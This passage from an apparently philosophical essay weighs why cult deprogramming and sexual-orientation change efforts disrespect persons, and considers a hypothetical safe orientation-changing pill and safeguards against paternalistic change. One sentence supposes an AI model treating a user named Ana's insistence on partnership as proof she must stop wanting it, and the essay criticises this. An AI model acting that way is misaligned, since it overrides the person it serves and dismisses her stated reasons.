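The remaining explanation is that both practices disrespect the person as she is. The parents in *Katz* heard their children explain in court why they wanted to stay, and took their reasons as further evidence of mind control. A therapist who treats a man's love for his partner as a symptom does something similar. This objection doesn't depend on whether the practices work or whether a church's teachings are true. But it doesn't apply to every attempt to change someone, since a friend who argues with a convert and listens to her answer still respects her.

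### A treatment that works

Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu, and separately Candice Delmas and Sean Aas, have considered which of these objections would remain if a safe and effective treatment could change sexual orientation and a person asked for it. Suppose Leo, a 35-year-old gay man, asks for a pill that does this. Nobody is pressuring him, and the pill works without side effects. Objections based on force, failure or harm to Leo then give no reason to refuse him.

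Whether a bad standard is involved depends on why Leo asks. If he has come to believe that gay people are defective, he is asking a doctor to act on a falsehood, and she should at least tell him so. But he may not believe that, and may instead be married to a woman he loves and wish that he desired her. One way to check the clinic's standard is to imagine a straight man who loves a male friend and wants a pill that would let him desire the friend. The clinic is ranking one orientation above the other if it would treat only Leo, but not if it would treat both men on the same terms.

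The charge of disrespect is also weaker when Leo makes the request himself. On Silver's view, a person has the right to stay as he is, but he doesn't have to use it. A doctor could still treat Leo disrespectfully, for example by assuming that any gay man would want the pill. If she asks about his reasons and takes them seriously, it is hard to see how she wrongs him by helping.

The pill would also affect people who don't want it. Parents could demand that a gay teenage son take it, and it would change his orientation, which talk therapy probably can't do. A government that imprisons gay people could offer them the pill as an alternative to prison. Officials in a safer country could then tell a gay refugee that he doesn't need asylum. Everyone who refused the pill would have to explain why, and strangers might start to treat them as having chosen the hardships of being gay.

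Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 gay people in a hostile town took the pill. The other 600 would have fewer possible partners and fewer allies, and their neighbours would have less reason to become more tolerant. If 300 of the 400 took it only because of the hostility, most of the apparent demand for it would come from prejudice.

These are strong reasons not to sell such a pill freely in a society like ours, but they don't show that Leo would be wronged by getting it. If the state refuses him, it burdens him to protect other people from a prejudice he didn't cause. That may be fair while the prejudice is severe, but it becomes harder to defend as the prejudice fades. The conflict is much smaller with today's therapies, because banning them doesn't deprive an adult like Leo of a change he could otherwise have had.

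### What the history supports

Anyone who claims to know what another person should want needs a way to discover that he is wrong. The parents in *Katz* had none, because they treated their children's protests as symptoms. Someone who says that a person can't judge for herself should have to show it with separate evidence, such as her inability to feed herself or follow a conversation, and not with the opinion he wants to change. He should have to show it to somebody with no stake in the answer, and his love for her isn't evidence. An AI assistant would be reasoning as those parents did if it took Ana's insistence on partnership as proof that she badly needed to stop wanting it.

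Milder measures should come before any attempt to change the person. Delgado's own remedies include compulsory disclosure and cooling-off periods, which would give recruits the facts while their minds are still clear. Anthony proposed voluntary, non-ideological counselling for members about the new religions and their motives for joining. Members must be free to leave the sessions and go back to the group, or the counselling becomes a form of deprogramming.

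Anyone who offers to change people should also follow up everyone who starts, including those who drop out or don't change, and compare them with similar people who received nothing. Grateful clients are poor evidence for the same reason that grateful former cult members are. If the provider makes false promises, clients should be able to sue, as they did in New Jersey.

The standard needs the most scrutiny, because everyone involved may be mistaken about it. A psychiatrist in 1952 who consulted his colleagues, his textbooks and many of his patients might have found only support for the view that homosexuality was an illness. He would have been more likely to discover the error by talking to gay people who were content with their lives and had never needed a psychiatrist.
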